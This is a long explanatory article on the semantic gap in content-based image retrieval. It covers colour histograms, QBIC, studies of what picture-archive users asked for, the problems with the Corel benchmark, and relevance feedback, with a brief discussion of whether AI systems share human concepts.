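# The semantic gap in image retrieval and whether AI shares human concepts

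## What the semantic gap is

Content-based image retrieval searches a picture collection using what a computer can calculate from the pictures, rather than words that people have attached to them. It became a busy research field in the 1990s, and users kept getting back pictures that looked like the example they had submitted but showed something else. Researchers named this problem the semantic gap, the mismatch between what a computer can extract from an image and what the image means to a particular person in a particular situation.

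The computer scientist Theo Pavlidis gives a typical example in *Limitations of Content-based Image Retrieval* (2008). He submitted a photograph of a black dog, in front of a yellow wall and above a light brown floor, to a public image-tagging site called ALIPR. The site matched it to athletes in black-and-yellow striped shirts, and to pornographic pictures, because the brown of the floor is close to the colour of human skin. Pavlidis inferred that the site was comparing colour histograms, which record how much of each colour a picture contains. He was trying such tools because one of his dogs had died and his wife wanted an album of every photograph of the dog, but very few of the several thousand pictures on his computer were labelled.

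### Searching by words and searching by content

The older way to find a picture is to search the words someone has attached to it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2007), in *A survey of content-based image retrieval with high-level semantics*, trace this method to the 1970s and give two drawbacks: writing the descriptions takes a great deal of labour, and people see different things in the same picture. Once the words exist, they are easy to search. Pavlidis explains that a word like "dog" is a fixed string of characters, so a computer can find every file that contains it by matching strings. But a photograph's file holds a colour value for each pixel, and no particular sequence of those values means "dog".

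A content-based system uses only the pixels of each picture. Before anyone searches, it computes and stores features, which are measurements of an image, for every picture in the collection. A feature is hand-designed if a person wrote its formula, as with a colour histogram, and learned if a neural network (a program that adjusts its internal numbers to fit examples) acquired the formula from training data. When a user submits an example picture, the system computes the same features for it and shows the pictures whose stored features are most similar, ranked by similarity.

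An example with invented numbers shows how the dog search goes wrong. Each histogram has only four colours, and the score for two pictures adds up the smaller of their two shares for each colour, so identical histograms score 1.

| Picture | Black | Yellow | Brown | Green | Score against the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query: dog by a yellow wall | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Athlete in a striped shirt | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
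| The same dog on a lawn | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The athlete wins easily, and every step has worked as designed.

Pavlidis attributes much of the trouble to there being far fewer possible histograms than possible pictures. If a picture has A pixels and each pixel can take L values, there are L^A possible pictures but fewer than A^L possible histograms. With 10,000 pixels that are each black or white, there are 2^10,000 pictures and only 10,001 histograms, one for each possible number of black pixels. Very different pictures must therefore share a histogram. A small collection may not contain such pictures, which is one reason a method can look impressive in its inventors' paper and then fail on the web. Pavlidis compares this to indexing only the first three letters of each word. In a folder of articles about food, "app" will find apples, but elsewhere it will also find applications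 and apparel. Grouping different pictures is not a fault in itself, since the word "dog" also covers countless different pictures, but histograms group pictures whose content is unrelated.

Many current systems use a learned feature called an embedding, a list of numbers (often hundreds of them) that one can treat as the coordinates of a point in space. The individual numbers have no names, unlike the colours in a histogram. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction from the origin. It is calculated by multiplying the lists entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by each point's distance from the origin. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each distance is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Against (−4, 3), the list (3, 4) scores 0, and against (−3, −4) it scores −1.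 Distance from the origin doesn't affect the score, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1.

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn to represent pictures and sentences in the same space by training on huge numbers of image–text pairs from the web. *Intelligent Image Search Algorithms Fusing Visual Large Models* (2025) notes that users can then search unlabelled pictures by describing what they should show. The distinction between searching by words and searching by content is therefore becoming less clear. However, a high similarity score does not guarantee a shared meaning. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports that an almost empty image can outrank the true match in several kinds of model.

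### The review that defined the gap

The standard definition of the semantic gap comes from *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years* by Smeulders, Worring and colleagues (2000), a survey of some 200 publications. They blamed most of the disappointment with early systems on a failure to recognise the gap and what it meant for design. They began with what people want from such systems and what kinds of pictures they search, because both affect how wide the gap is.

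Some users want one specific image, or another picture of an object they already have a picture of. The review's examples are stamps, art and industrial components, and Pavlidis's search for his dog also fits here. Other users want any picture from a category. Still others start with no definite aim and browse by association, changing the query as they find interesting things. Smeulders and colleagues thought the gap affects browsing most, because people grasp a picture's meaning immediately and expect the computer to do the same. Later researchers call the search for the same object instance retrieval and the search for the same category or meaning semantic retrieval. Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Content-based Image Retrieval and the Semantic Gap in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that meaning plays little part in finding the same object. This difference between the two kinds of retrieval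 matters for the tests of learned features.

The pictures may come from a narrow or a broad domain. In a narrow domain, such as faces photographed from the front against a plain background, appearance varies little and predictably. In a broad domain it varies without limit, even among pictures that mean the same thing. Smeulders and colleagues named the internet as the broadest domain. The gap between measurements and meaning is fairly small in a narrow domain because a designer can build in what is known about the pictures, such as a geometric model of frontal faces, while nobody has such a model for everything on the web.

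A separate problem, which arises before any question of meaning, is the difference between an object in the world and what a recording of it preserves. Smeulders and colleagues call this the sensory gap. Two different solid objects can produce identical photographs, and one object can produce very different photographs as the light, the viewpoint or the things in front of it change. Some features solve part of this problem by ignoring changes in recording conditions. Hue, for instance, stays the same when an object turns relative to the lamp and the camera. But a feature that ignores too much can no longer tell objects apart, and Smeulders and colleagues argue that how much it should ignore depends on what the user intends.

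Smeulders and colleagues describe the semantic gap as the difference between the information one can extract from visual data and "the interpretation that the same data have for a user in ...". They give the example of searching for a chair. One user may accept anything called a chair, another wants only red chairs, a third wants only chairs that look just like a given one, and a fourth wants to retrieve the exact same image of that chair. All of them want something similar to a picture of a chair, but they mean different things by "similar".

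### What the shorthand leaves out

Many later writers shorten this to a contrast between low-level features (colour, texture, shape) and high-level concepts (flowers, say, or a joyful crowd). The Encyclopedia of Multimedia's *Semantic Image Representation and Indexing* defines the gap this way, and so does *Image Search Engines*, an overview chapter from Smeulders's own university in Amsterdam. The clearest case is *Image Retrieval And Classification Using Local Feature Vectors* (2014), which keeps the phrase "lack of coincidence" from the original definition but applies it to low-level features and the high-level concepts "present in the images". Its example is the sun and an orange, which have similar colours but little else in common. Liu and colleagues also report a narrower usage, based on the researcher John Eakins's three levels of query: primitive features, objects of a given type,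 and abstract attributes such as the mood of a crowd. In this usage, the semantic gap is only the step from the first level to the second.

Smeulders and colleagues are partly responsible for this, since they also wrote of "the simplicity of available visual features and the richness of the user semantics". But that phrase still mentions the user. Treating concepts as contained in the images leaves out the user and the situation, and makes the gap look like a pure recognition problem that good enough features would solve.

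*Mind the Gap* (Hare, Lewis and colleagues, 2006) discusses a photograph from around 1952 titled "Roomy Fridge". Its description identifies the refrigerator as an English Electric 76A, and the archive's keywords include "kitchen appliance", "black & white", "female" and "bending". Suppose a historian of domestic life, a collector of old refrigerators and a designer who needs a figure bending down all submit this photograph as their query. A system that ranks images by their pixels alone must give all three the same list, however good its features are, and that list cannot be the best one for each of them.

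The gap has two parts. Better features could close the feature part, which includes telling a dog from a striped shirt or an orange from the sun. This part varies a good deal from one request to the next. Smeulders and colleagues expected sunsets to be much easier to find than lamps, and they already thought that closing this part would take learning from data. The context part depends on who is asking and why, and closing it takes information from outside the image.

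Hare and colleagues made a similar division at a slightly different point. They separated the step from computed descriptors to object labels from the step from labels to full meaning. They illustrate the second step with a system that finds people and buildings in a picture but does not recognise a demonstration involving police and students. Much of that example belongs to the feature part, because a system with better features may well learn to recognise a demonstration. Hare and colleagues also describe requests that depend on an object's significance, such as the last time something happened. These are much closer to the context part, because that significance is a fact about the world that cannot be measured from the pixels.

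Some context is inside the picture. Pavlidis describes two sentences, one ending in "mentally ill" and the other in "Superbowl III", printed so that the last word looks identical in both. A reader tells them apart by the neighbouring words. Those words are in the image, so a better feature can use them too, and this kind of context therefore belongs to the feature part.

The rest has to come from the user. Smeulders and colleagues wrote that the meaning of an image "can only be defined in context", and concluded that interaction should be an integral part of a retrieval system rather than a last resort. In one method they describe, the user marks some results as relevant and others as irrelevant. The system then compares how much each feature varies among the relevant pictures with how much it varies among all the marked ones. If the relevant pictures are similar in shape but the whole marked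 set is not, shape probably matters to this user, and the system gives it more weight. Today, users can also provide some of this information by typing a sentence. A model can also learn to guess what most people want when they submit a picture of a dog, which helps the average user but not the one who wanted the yellow wall.

### Scoring a search

Researchers usually score retrieval with two measures borrowed from text search. Precision is the share of returned pictures that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant pictures that the system returned. Suppose a collection of 1,000 pictures includes 20 of dogs, and a search for dogs returns ten pictures, six of which show dogs. Precision is 6/10, or 0.6, and recall is 6/20, or 0.3. Returning the entire collection would raise recall to 1 and drop precision to 0.02.

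Because image search produces a ranked list, many tests instead report average precision, which is the mean of the precision values measured from the top of the list down to each relevant picture. If the only two relevant pictures rank first and fourth, the values are 1 and 0.5, and the average precision is 0.75. Mean average precision is the mean of this figure over many queries.

All of these measures require somebody to decide beforehand which pictures are relevant. Smeulders and colleagues considered this much less reliable for pictures than for texts, because a picture without words is open to more interpretations. Test designers avoid the problem by setting a rule. *Anchor Divergence for Semantic Geometry in Contrastive Learning* (2026), which compares a new similarity measure with cosine similarity, counts a picture from ImageNet (a large collection of photographs sorted into classes)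 as relevant if it has the same class as the query. Another of its tests uses style as the criterion. An oil painting of a dog would match a photograph of a dog under the class rule but not under the style rule. Because either rule stands in for the user and the situation, a high score is good evidence about the feature part of the gap but almost none about the context part.

### Three senses of sharing a concept

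The feature part of the gap raises the larger question of whether an AI represents the world with the concepts people use. Saying that an AI "shares" a concept such as *dog* can mean at least three things, each requiring different evidence.

The AI may apply the word to the same things people do. Category search and labelling tests measure this. A model can do well on ordinary objects but still make mistakes with less literal meanings. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026) finds a pattern consistent with this problem in CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP. They seem to confuse the objects visible in a picture with the abstract meaning of a phrase, so they match a picture with an eye in it to "eye candy".

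The AI may also have the same similarity structure as people, meaning the whole pattern of which things it treats as more or less alike. Two models can differ in this even if both label every dog, cat and truck correctly. For example, the typical cosine similarity might be 0.8 between dogs and cats and 0.1 between dogs and trucks in the first model, and the reverse in the second. A labelling test could not distinguish them, but most people would say that only the first has anything like their idea of a dog.

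An AI that retrieves the right images may be relying on cues unrelated to their subject. In *Report on the imageCLEF Experiment*, Müller, Geissbühler and Ruch (2004) ran a visual search on a collection of historical photographs, which returned the query image and several others of the queen, apparently at the same event. Anyone scoring the results would have counted those pictures as correct. But the search had matched their grey levels and, above all, the frame around them, probably because they came from the same camera and scanner. With a different scanner, the search might well have missed the other pictures, even though they would still have shown the queen.

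Of the three, agreement on labels is the easiest to measure but the least useful for predicting what happens in new cases, because a cue that happens to go with the queen in one collection may not go with her in the next. This matters for an AI that receives its goals in human terms. If it is told to keep patients healthy, what it does depends on what it counts as "healthy" in cases that nobody had in mind when giving the instruction. An AI could agree with people on every familiar case by relying on some other cue, then disagree with them once that cue no longer matched what they meant. The arguments about whether an AI would use human concepts depend largely on how likely this is.

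## Studies of what people ask picture archives for

The size of the context part of the gap depends on what people want from pictures. Much of the evidence comes from the years when people usually telephoned or wrote to a picture library to ask for a photograph, and staff searched for it. From the early 1990s, information scientists collected these requests and counted what people had asked for.

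### Sorting the requests

Most of the counts use categories derived from the art historian Erwin Panofsky, who distinguished three levels of understanding a picture. Collins (1998), in *Providing Subject Access to Images*, illustrates the first two with a photograph of a man in military uniform holding what look like pieces of aluminium foil. At the pre-iconographic level, a viewer needs only everyday experience to see this. At the iconographic level, a viewer who knows the story of the supposed flying saucer crash at Roswell in 1947 also recognises Major Jesse Marcel with the debris. At the iconological level, the viewer interprets the picture as an expression of the attitudes of a nation, a period or a class, and people rarely agree on such interpretations.

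In 1986 Sara Shatford, a specialist in cataloguing, adapted these levels to ordinary photographs. She separated what a picture is *of* from what it is *about*. A picture is of something general and something specific at the same time. *User needs and indexing practices in a digital newspaper photograph archive* (Markkula, 2008) gives Shatford's example of a photograph of the Brooklyn Bridge, which is also a photograph of a bridge. A picture is about the idea or feeling it conveys. Shatford applied these distinctions to who, what, where and when, so a date is a specific "when" and winter is a general one.

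In *Towards intelligent image retrieval* (2002), John Eakins sorts queries into three levels by how much the system must infer. At level 1, the user asks for colours, textures or shapes, such as yellow or blue stars arranged in a ring. At level 2, the system must infer what the objects are, as in a request for a passenger train crossing a bridge. At level 3, it must reason about what they signify, as in a request for pictures that illustrate pageantry.

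The "Roomy Fridge" photograph could answer a request at any of these levels. Enser, Sandom and Lewis (2005) collected the third request below, along with the picture a library chose for it, in *Surveying the Reality of Semantic Image Retrieval*. The other requests are invented.

| Request | Shatford's subject | Eakins's level | What a system needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A black-and-white picture, wider than it is tall | None | 1 | The pixels |
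| A refrigerator and a woman bending down | General | 2 | Features that recognise refrigerators and postures |
| A photo of a 1950s fridge | General, with a date | 2 | The same, plus a date |
| An English Electric 76A | Specific | 2 | A caption, or knowledge of what that model looks like |
| Domestic life in post-war Britain | Abstract | 3 | Some idea of what the picture could stand for |

Eakins concluded from the studies then available that most requests to picture libraries were at level 2 and very few at level 1. Better object recognition would meet only some of these level 2 requests. Level 2 covers three of the five rows, and a system that recognises every refrigerator would still fail on two of those three.

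### What people asked for

Four studies counted requests in enough detail to compare. Peter Enser and Colin McGregor did the first, and Collins reports its figures. Armitage and Enser did the second, which Markkula describes. Markkula and Eero Sormunen did the fieldwork for the third at *Aamulehti*, a Finnish daily newspaper.

| Study | Archive | Requests | What the researchers counted | Main results |
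|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enser and McGregor | Hulton Deutsch Collection, a commercial library in England | 2,722 | Whole requests | 69% for a unique subject; 52% narrowed by a time, place or other condition; 34% gave a time |
| Armitage and Enser | Seven collections of still and moving images | Almost 2,000 | Each concept in a request, on Shatford's scheme | Named objects and places most common; kinds of object and event also common; abstract subjects rare |
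| Markkula and Sormunen | *Aamulehti*'s photograph archive | 108 | Whole requests, by main focus | 59% for a named person, building or place; 21% for a kind of thing; 8% for a theme; 8% for a news event, film or programme; 3% for a known photograph |
| Collins | Two historical photograph archives in North Carolina | 187 | Each type of term in a request | 57% had a general subject term; 42% a specific one; 43% a time; 27% a place |

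Enser and McGregor called a request "unique" if it was for one particular thing, such as the paddle steamer *Medway Queen*, rather than any paddle steamer. By the same definition, about 70% of the *Aamulehti* requests were unique, almost exactly the same as the Hulton figure. Hare and colleagues cite a similar result for archive film, where 68% of requests included at least one uniquely defined element. One such request was for the racing driver Stirling Moss winning a trophy at Brands Hatch on 30 August 1968.

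Collins's figures seem to contradict this, since general terms outnumber specific ones. Part of the difference comes from how the studies counted requests. One patron wanted "Ray Anderson, sky-diving, 1930s". Enser and McGregor would have counted that once, as a unique request with conditions attached, but Collins counted it under a personal name, an activity and a decade. Collins's totals imply that 25 of the 187 requests contained both general and specific subject terms. Collins also counted towns and counties separately from subjects, so a request could name a place without counting as specific.

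The rest of the difference probably comes from who was asking. Newspapers need pictures of people in the news, while Collins's patrons included many individuals doing personal research and organisations looking for something to exhibit. Markkula summarises a 2005 analysis of searches at a commercial image provider whose users worked in fields such as advertising and graphic design. The analysis also found fewer requests for specific things than the earlier studies had. The 70% figure is therefore best read as describing newspapers and the libraries that serve them. Depending on the archive, between a fifth and rather more than half of requests were for a kind of thing, or at least mentioned one, and better features help most with these.

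Hardly anyone asked for a picture by its colour or texture, and Hare and colleagues call such requests "very rare indeed". Only 7% of Collins's requests included any visual condition, such as whether the picture was in colour or black and white, or showed an interior or an exterior. The early content-based systems therefore offered a kind of search that archive users seldom made. Enser and Sandom (2003), in *Towards a Comprehensive Survey of the Semantic Gap in Visual Image Retrieval*, point to trademarks and fabric patterns as exceptions. These have no scene or background to confuse the matching, and a searcher often wants whatever looks most like the example.

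People use different words to describe a picture than to request one. Corinne Jörgensen asked people to describe images and sorted the attributes they mentioned into perceptual (nameable without interpretation), interpretive (such as a person's occupation or mood) and reactive (such as the viewer's own pleasure or uncertainty). Perceptual attributes came up most often. In *Classification of User Image Descriptions*, 30 participants preferred general descriptions to specific or abstract ones. These findings are compatible with the archive studies, because someone looking at a stranger's photograph can only call it "a man at a desk", while a journalist with an article to illustrate already knows the man's name. A search system tuned on strangers' descriptions would therefore learn the wrong vocabulary for journalists' requests.

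### Where the missing knowledge could come from

Hare and colleagues describe five levels, from lowest to highest: the raw image, descriptors, combinations of descriptors that correspond to objects, the names of objects, and full meaning. Their two steps go from descriptors to names and from names to full meaning. In their example, the names are "wolf", "snow" and "road", and the full meaning is a wolf on a road, with snow on the roadside, in Yosemite National Park in California, at 23:19:11 GMT on 24 January 2004.

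Most research at the time addressed the step from descriptors to names, while most users phrased their requests in terms of the top level. But the last step in the wolf example is several steps. The image shows that the wolf is *on* the road, so a better feature could supply that relation. The time is not visible, though a camera's clock might have recorded it. Yosemite would be recognizable from a famous cliff in the background, but not from a snowy roadside.

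Enser, Sandom and colleagues (2007), in *Facing the reality of semantic image retrieval*, concluded that automatic techniques could interpret only visible features at the general end of the scale. This is less true now for some of the names people ask for. Enser and Sandom had already observed that a viewer recognises President Bush by matching a remembered appearance to a name. A model trained on captioned pictures from the web can learn that link for a famous face the same way it learns what a dog looks like. The knowledge still comes from outside the picture, but from other people's captions rather than from the user. The model has little to learn from when a local school appears in few captioned pictures, so identifying the school requires a record attached to the photograph.

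Dates can be ambiguous. A model might well place a refrigerator in the 1950s from its shape, but "a photo of a 1950s fridge" could mean a photograph taken in the 1950s or one taken last week in a museum. Markkula found the same ambiguity with places. A country's name in a photograph's record could refer to where the photographer stood, what the picture shows, what it symbolises, or where a related news event was going to happen. A journalist who searched for "britain" got about 2,000 pictures, including every one taken there.

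A good caption could answer all of those questions for every later user. It can also record an object's significance, which people often ask about. But no caption can anticipate every purpose. Enser, Sandom and Lewis describe a request for pictures about the harm that prolonged weightlessness does to the heart. The library supplied a drawing titled "Heart block", whose record mentions strain on the right ventricle but nothing about space. Somebody had to connect that condition to the request. Hare and colleagues quote another customer who wanted "George V's coronation but not procession or any royals", which is hard to satisfy with a system that ranks pictures by what they contain.

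Image retrieval can partly handle requests for moods. Eight of Collins's 187 requests included subjective conditions, such as "small town feel" and "images old people can relate to". A learned feature might help with the first, since small towns have a recognizable look. The second depends on which old people are meant and what they remember.

### What the requests leave out

People fit their requests to what they think a library can deliver. Markkula and Sormunen borrow the term "compromised need" for the version of a need that reaches the archivist, who may then reword it when writing it down. They could check how much this matters because they also sat with eight *Aamulehti* journalists through 20 illustration tasks, which produced 27 search topics.

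The journalists' requests to archivists differed a good deal from their own searches. Kinds of things, such as a cow in a pasture, made up 23 of the 108 requests and none of the 27 topics they searched for themselves. Abstract themes were more common in their own searches, at 5 of the 27 topics compared with 9 of the 108 requests. The journalists said that a theme was easier to look for than to explain to an archivist, after which "you get a stack of photos which are totally wrong". The sample of searches is small, but it comes from the same newsroom as the requests, so a difference in the kind of user is unlikely to explain the gap.

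The journalists also searched for names when their needs were general, because searching by name worked. One who wanted a picture of a rain forest searched for the names of Indian tribes. Someone reading a log of those searches would think the journalist was interested in particular peoples. Markkula concludes that specific needs may dominate partly because it was hard to search for anything else. If so, the studies overstate how often people want a named thing, and good object recognition could serve a larger share of requests than the counts suggest.

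Other evidence suggests that context plays a larger part than the requests reveal. The journalists first chose a few candidate pictures, reading the captions to check what was happening in each. The final choice was made later, often by a different person, and depended on how the pictures looked together on the page. The direction a man was looking could decide it. Few of these conditions appear in the requests, and the journalists struggled to put them into words even while choosing. Some printed pictures did not meet the conditions in the original request. Markkula reports that another researcher found some journalists at Danish newspapers who gave the archivist the article and let them choose, and others who cared only about the picture's size.

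Archive users are mostly professionals, and many of them need pictures to illustrate something, so their requests may not be typical of other people's. Web searches offer a partial check. *A comparative analysis of web image and textual queries* (Pu, 2005) found that people searching the web for images made more specific requests than people searching for text, refined them more often, and more often got no results. So people outside newsrooms also make specific requests.

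All these counts were made before systems could search unlabelled pictures using a sentence. If people ask for what they expect to get, the proportions should have shifted since, probably towards the scenes and kinds of things that older systems handled badly. The size of any shift can't be worked out from the old percentages. Some requests still need a record or a conversation for the same reasons as before, because even a newer model can't determine the time from the snow in the wolf picture.

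## Retrieval tests of hand-designed features

People who wrote to picture archives rarely asked for a colour or a texture, but the retrieval systems of the 1990s could measure only colours, textures and simple shapes. Their designers hoped that pictures with the same meaning would usually be similar on these measures, and for some kinds of search they were.

### How QBIC measured a picture

*The Query By Image Content (QBIC) System* (Ashley, Flickner and colleagues, 1995) describes a prototype that IBM developed at its Almaden Research Center. A user could pick a colour from a colour wheel, choose a texture from a palette or draw a shape on the screen. Users could also combine these, for instance to ask for pictures with a green background and a round red object in the upper left. The test collection had a little over 2,300 images. QBIC ranked the whole collection by similarity to the query,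 so it returned results even when no image was a good match.

QBIC described a picture's colours with a histogram, which counts the pixels in each of 256 bins of similar colours. It also stored the picture's average colour as three numbers. Averages are quick to compare, so QBIC used them to discard clearly different pictures before comparing the histograms of the rest.

For texture, QBIC adapted three measures that Hideyuki Tamura and colleagues had designed in 1978 to match what people notice about surfaces. Coarseness is the typical size of the pattern, so gravel scores higher than sand. A program finds it by averaging the brightness around each pixel over windows of several sizes and recording the size at which neighbouring windows differ most. Contrast measures how widely brightness varies. Directionality measures whether the edges mostly run the same way, as in corduroy, or in all directions,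 as in felt.

Shape was harder, because a program must know where an object ends before it can measure the outline. Smeulders and colleagues thought automatic methods were unlikely to find these boundaries in general photographs. In QBIC, a person identified each object by drawing a rough outline around it, and the software shifted the line onto the nearest edges in the picture. It then computed the object's area, the direction of its longest axis, how stretched it was and how circular it was. One common formula for circularity is 4π times the area divided by the square of the perimeter, which gives 1 for a circle, 0.79 for a square and 0.50 for a strip four times as long as it is wide.

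### A sunset and an orange

*Color Indexing* (Swain and Ballard, 1991) introduced histogram intersection, the scoring rule in the black dog example, which adds up the smaller of two shares for each colour. The next example uses only three colours, with a photograph of a sunset as the query.

| Picture | Orange | Blue | Dark | Score against the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query: a sunset | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
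| An orange on dark cloth | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| A bluish sunset | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.6 |

The fruit ranks first. The calculation makes two separate errors, because it treats two unlike things as similar and two like things as different.

Using more colours, and so narrower bins, would reduce the first error but tend to make the second one worse. If the fruit and the sun are slightly different oranges, narrower bins will separate their scores. But splitting a bin can never raise an intersection score, so the two sunsets will score the same as before or lower.

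Histogram intersection ignores how similar different colours are, so a picture full of orange and a picture full of reddish orange can score 0. QBIC instead took the difference between the two pictures in each bin, multiplied the differences together in pairs, and weighted each product by how similar the two colours were. Suppose that blue and dark are half similar and that orange is unlike both. The distance from the query is then 0.01 for the fruit and 0.32 for the bluish sunset, and a smaller distance means a closer match. This puts the fruit even further ahead of the bluish sunset than histogram intersection did, because the colours of the two sunsets are far apart.

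### Finding the same object again

Swain and Ballard designed their method for a different purpose, to help a robot recognise particular objects it had seen before. They stored histograms of 66 objects, such as cereal boxes, soup cans and shirts, and matched 32 other photographs of these objects against them. The right object came first in 29 of the 32 tests and second in the other three. In one of those three, a can of chicken soup with rice ranked above the correct box of Raisin Bran. The right object still came first in 22 tests when more than half of each photograph was cut away, and in 15 when the photographs were shrunk to 16 by 11 pixels.

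This is instance retrieval, and Swain and Ballard explain why colour suits it. An object's colour usually has little to do with what kind of thing it is. They point out that knowing coffee cups can be red and white doesn't help anyone find a coffee cup, but if your own cup is red and white, its colours are a very good way to find it.

Lighting was the main weakness. When Swain and Ballard simulated a 60% drop in brightness, the right object on average ranked above only about 62% of the others, compared with 50% for guessing. They then divided each pixel's red, green and blue values by their sum, which cancels out the overall brightness. This made the method immune to dimmer light, but the number of times the right object ranked first fell from 29 to 15. After the division, white, grey and black objects all have the same colour, because each has equal amounts of red, green and blue.

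In *Color Constant Color Indexing*, Funt and Finlayson (1995) offered a better remedy, recording the ratios between the colours of neighbouring points. If the light halves, both points become half as bright and the ratio stays the same. They report that this worked very well even when the light varied across the scene. Smeulders and colleagues note that the method loses some of its power to tell objects apart. For example, a plain red sheet and a plain green sheet both have a ratio of 1 everywhere.

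Features like these are meant to remove the effects of lighting, but sometimes the lighting is what the user wants. Worring, Bagdanov and colleagues note in *Interactive Indexing and Retrieval of Multimedia Content* that the properties such features discard still strongly affect how people experience a picture or a sound. Their example is a piece of music that is far more annoying when it is loud. The problem is worse for sunsets, because a feature that fully corrected for the colour of the light would match a beach at sunset to the same beach at noon. This would be useless for finding sunsets, though it would help someone looking for that beach.

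### Sunsets and lamps

Smeulders and colleagues used sunsets as their example of an easy search. Finding one may amount to finding a large orange disc near the centre of the picture. Lamps are harder to search for, though most people may not expect it, because their designs vary so much. A chandelier, a bendable desk lamp and a paper lantern have no colour, texture or outline in common, and are grouped together because people use them for light.

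The rule also matches the orange on its dark cloth, which is a large orange disc near the centre, so the success of even the easy search depends on the collection. Almost every such disc will be the sun in a set of travel photographs, but many won't be if the set includes food photography. The rule misses the bluish sunset whatever the collection.

Hand-designed features work best when something causes the members of a category to look alike. Worring and colleagues sorted pictures from biomedical papers by how they were made, either with one of three kinds of microscopy or as images of gels, which biologists use to separate molecules. Using simple measures of colour, brightness and texture, they put 87.5% of the pictures in the right group. This is a good result, but the groups were unusually easy to tell apart because each technique gives its images a distinctive look.

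Fingerprints are another favourable case. In *The Holy Grail of Multimedia Information Retrieval*, Pavlidis (2008) calls fingerprint identification probably the most successful use of content-based retrieval. Nobody has a list of the visual details that identify a lamp, but specialists already knew which ridge details identify a finger, so the remaining task was to extract those details reliably.

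### The Corel photographs

Such examples show what kind of mistake to expect, but measuring how often it happens requires a large set of pictures that someone has already sorted. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many researchers used stock photographs that the software company Corel sold on CDs. Each CD usually held 100 pictures on one theme, such as tigers or English pub signs, so a test could count a result as correct if it came from the same theme as the query.

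One system tested this way was SIMPLIcity, by James Wang, Jia Li and Gio Wiederhold. It first sorted pictures into broad kinds, such as photographs and drawn graphics, so it could use suitable features for each. Instead of using a single histogram for the whole picture, it divided each picture into regions and described them by colour, texture, shape and location. To compare two pictures, it matched all the regions of one with all the regions of the other. A region could match several others, so the comparison still worked if the program had wrongly cut one object in two.

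In one test, developers tried their system on ten themes with 100 pictures each, and counted how many of the first 100 results for each query came from the same theme. Random guessing would get about ten right. The system got more than 90 right for dinosaurs, but only about a third for beaches. The dinosaurs were drawings on plain backgrounds, which made them almost a narrow domain. The beach pictures varied much more and had a lot in common with other outdoor scenes.

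With differences this large, the overall score depends heavily on which themes the testers pick. If a system gets 95% right on easy themes and 35% on hard ones, it averages 41% on a test with one easy theme and nine hard ones, but 53% with three easy themes and seven hard ones. In *The Truth About Corel*, Muller, Marchand-Maillet and Pun (2002) showed that results on these photographs are highly sensitive to the choice of subset. Two published scores are therefore hard to compare unless both teams used the same pictures.

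Corel's pictures were also unusually easy to retrieve. Westerveld's *Experimental Evaluation of a Generative Probabilistic Image Retrieval Model on 'Easy' Data* attributes this to coherent themes with very similar pictures in each. Smeulders and colleagues had already warned about collections assembled from separate parts. If a collection is divided equally among pictures of interiors, prairies, ships and pigeons, telling the groups apart is easy. The difficult work is distinguishing pictures within each group, so the collection is in effect only a quarter as large as it seems.

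Pavlidis's warning that a small collection may contain no unrelated pictures with the same histogram applies here too. Smeulders and colleagues report an estimate that a 64-bin histogram can distinguish about 25,000 images under reasonable conditions. A set of 1,000 pictures is far below this limit and the web is far above it, so success on such a set is weak evidence of success on the web.

The number of features also matters when a system learns to separate categories from examples. Pavlidis cites a textbook result about classifiers that draw a flat boundary between two classes. With d features and 2(d + 1) examples, there is a 50% chance that such a boundary can separate the classes perfectly even if the examples are labeled at random. With 64 features, that is only 130 pictures. Pavlidis says the usual practice is therefore to have at least five times as many examples per class as features,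 which here would mean 320, but a Corel theme had 100. This warning doesn't apply to systems that only rank pictures by a fixed formula, since they learn nothing from the test set. The argument about shared histograms applies to both kinds of system.

Even a test with a large and varied collection would still assume that images have a correct categorisation, which Santini (2006), in *Benchmarking Without Ground Truth*, calls naive in many respects. The Corel tests make this assumption, and their scores would probably have been lower for real users, who don't all sort pictures the way Corel did. Müller, Geissbuhler and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Image Retrieval Applications*, write that after more than a decade of research there had been no general breakthrough in performance and that important real-world uses were fairly rare.

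### Learning from the user's choices

The journalists at *Aamulehti* often couldn't say what they wanted but could choose it when they saw it. Relevance feedback makes use of this ability by letting users mark results as relevant or irrelevant. One version weights each feature by 1 divided by its variance among the pictures marked relevant.

Suppose a system uses two features, the share of the image that is orange and the strength of horizontal edges, such as a horizon. The query is a sunset with values of 0.5 and 0.8. The system begins with a weight of 0.5 for each feature and measures the distance between the query and each image as the weighted sum of the squared differences in their feature values.

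| Picture | Orange | Horizontal edges | Distance before feedback | Distance after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An orange on a dark cloth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.079 |
| A bluish sunset | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.020 |

The fruit is closer at first. The user then marks three other sunsets as relevant, with orange and edge values of (0.1, 0.8), (0.5, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.9). The variance is about 0.047 for their share of orange and about 0.0067 for their horizontal edges, which is seven times smaller, so the edges get seven times the weight. Scaled to add up to 1, the new weights are 0.125 for orange and 0.875 for edges, and the bluish sunset moves ahead of the fruit.

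PicHunter, from the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, was designed for a user who had one particular picture in mind. For every picture in the collection, it kept a running probability that the picture was the target. At each step the user chose the pictures on the screen that were most like the target, and PicHunter updated all the probabilities on the assumption that people are more likely to choose pictures close to their target. In one version, the chance of choosing a picture was proportional to e^(−d/σ), where d is the distance between that picture and the target, and σ is larger if people choose less consistently.

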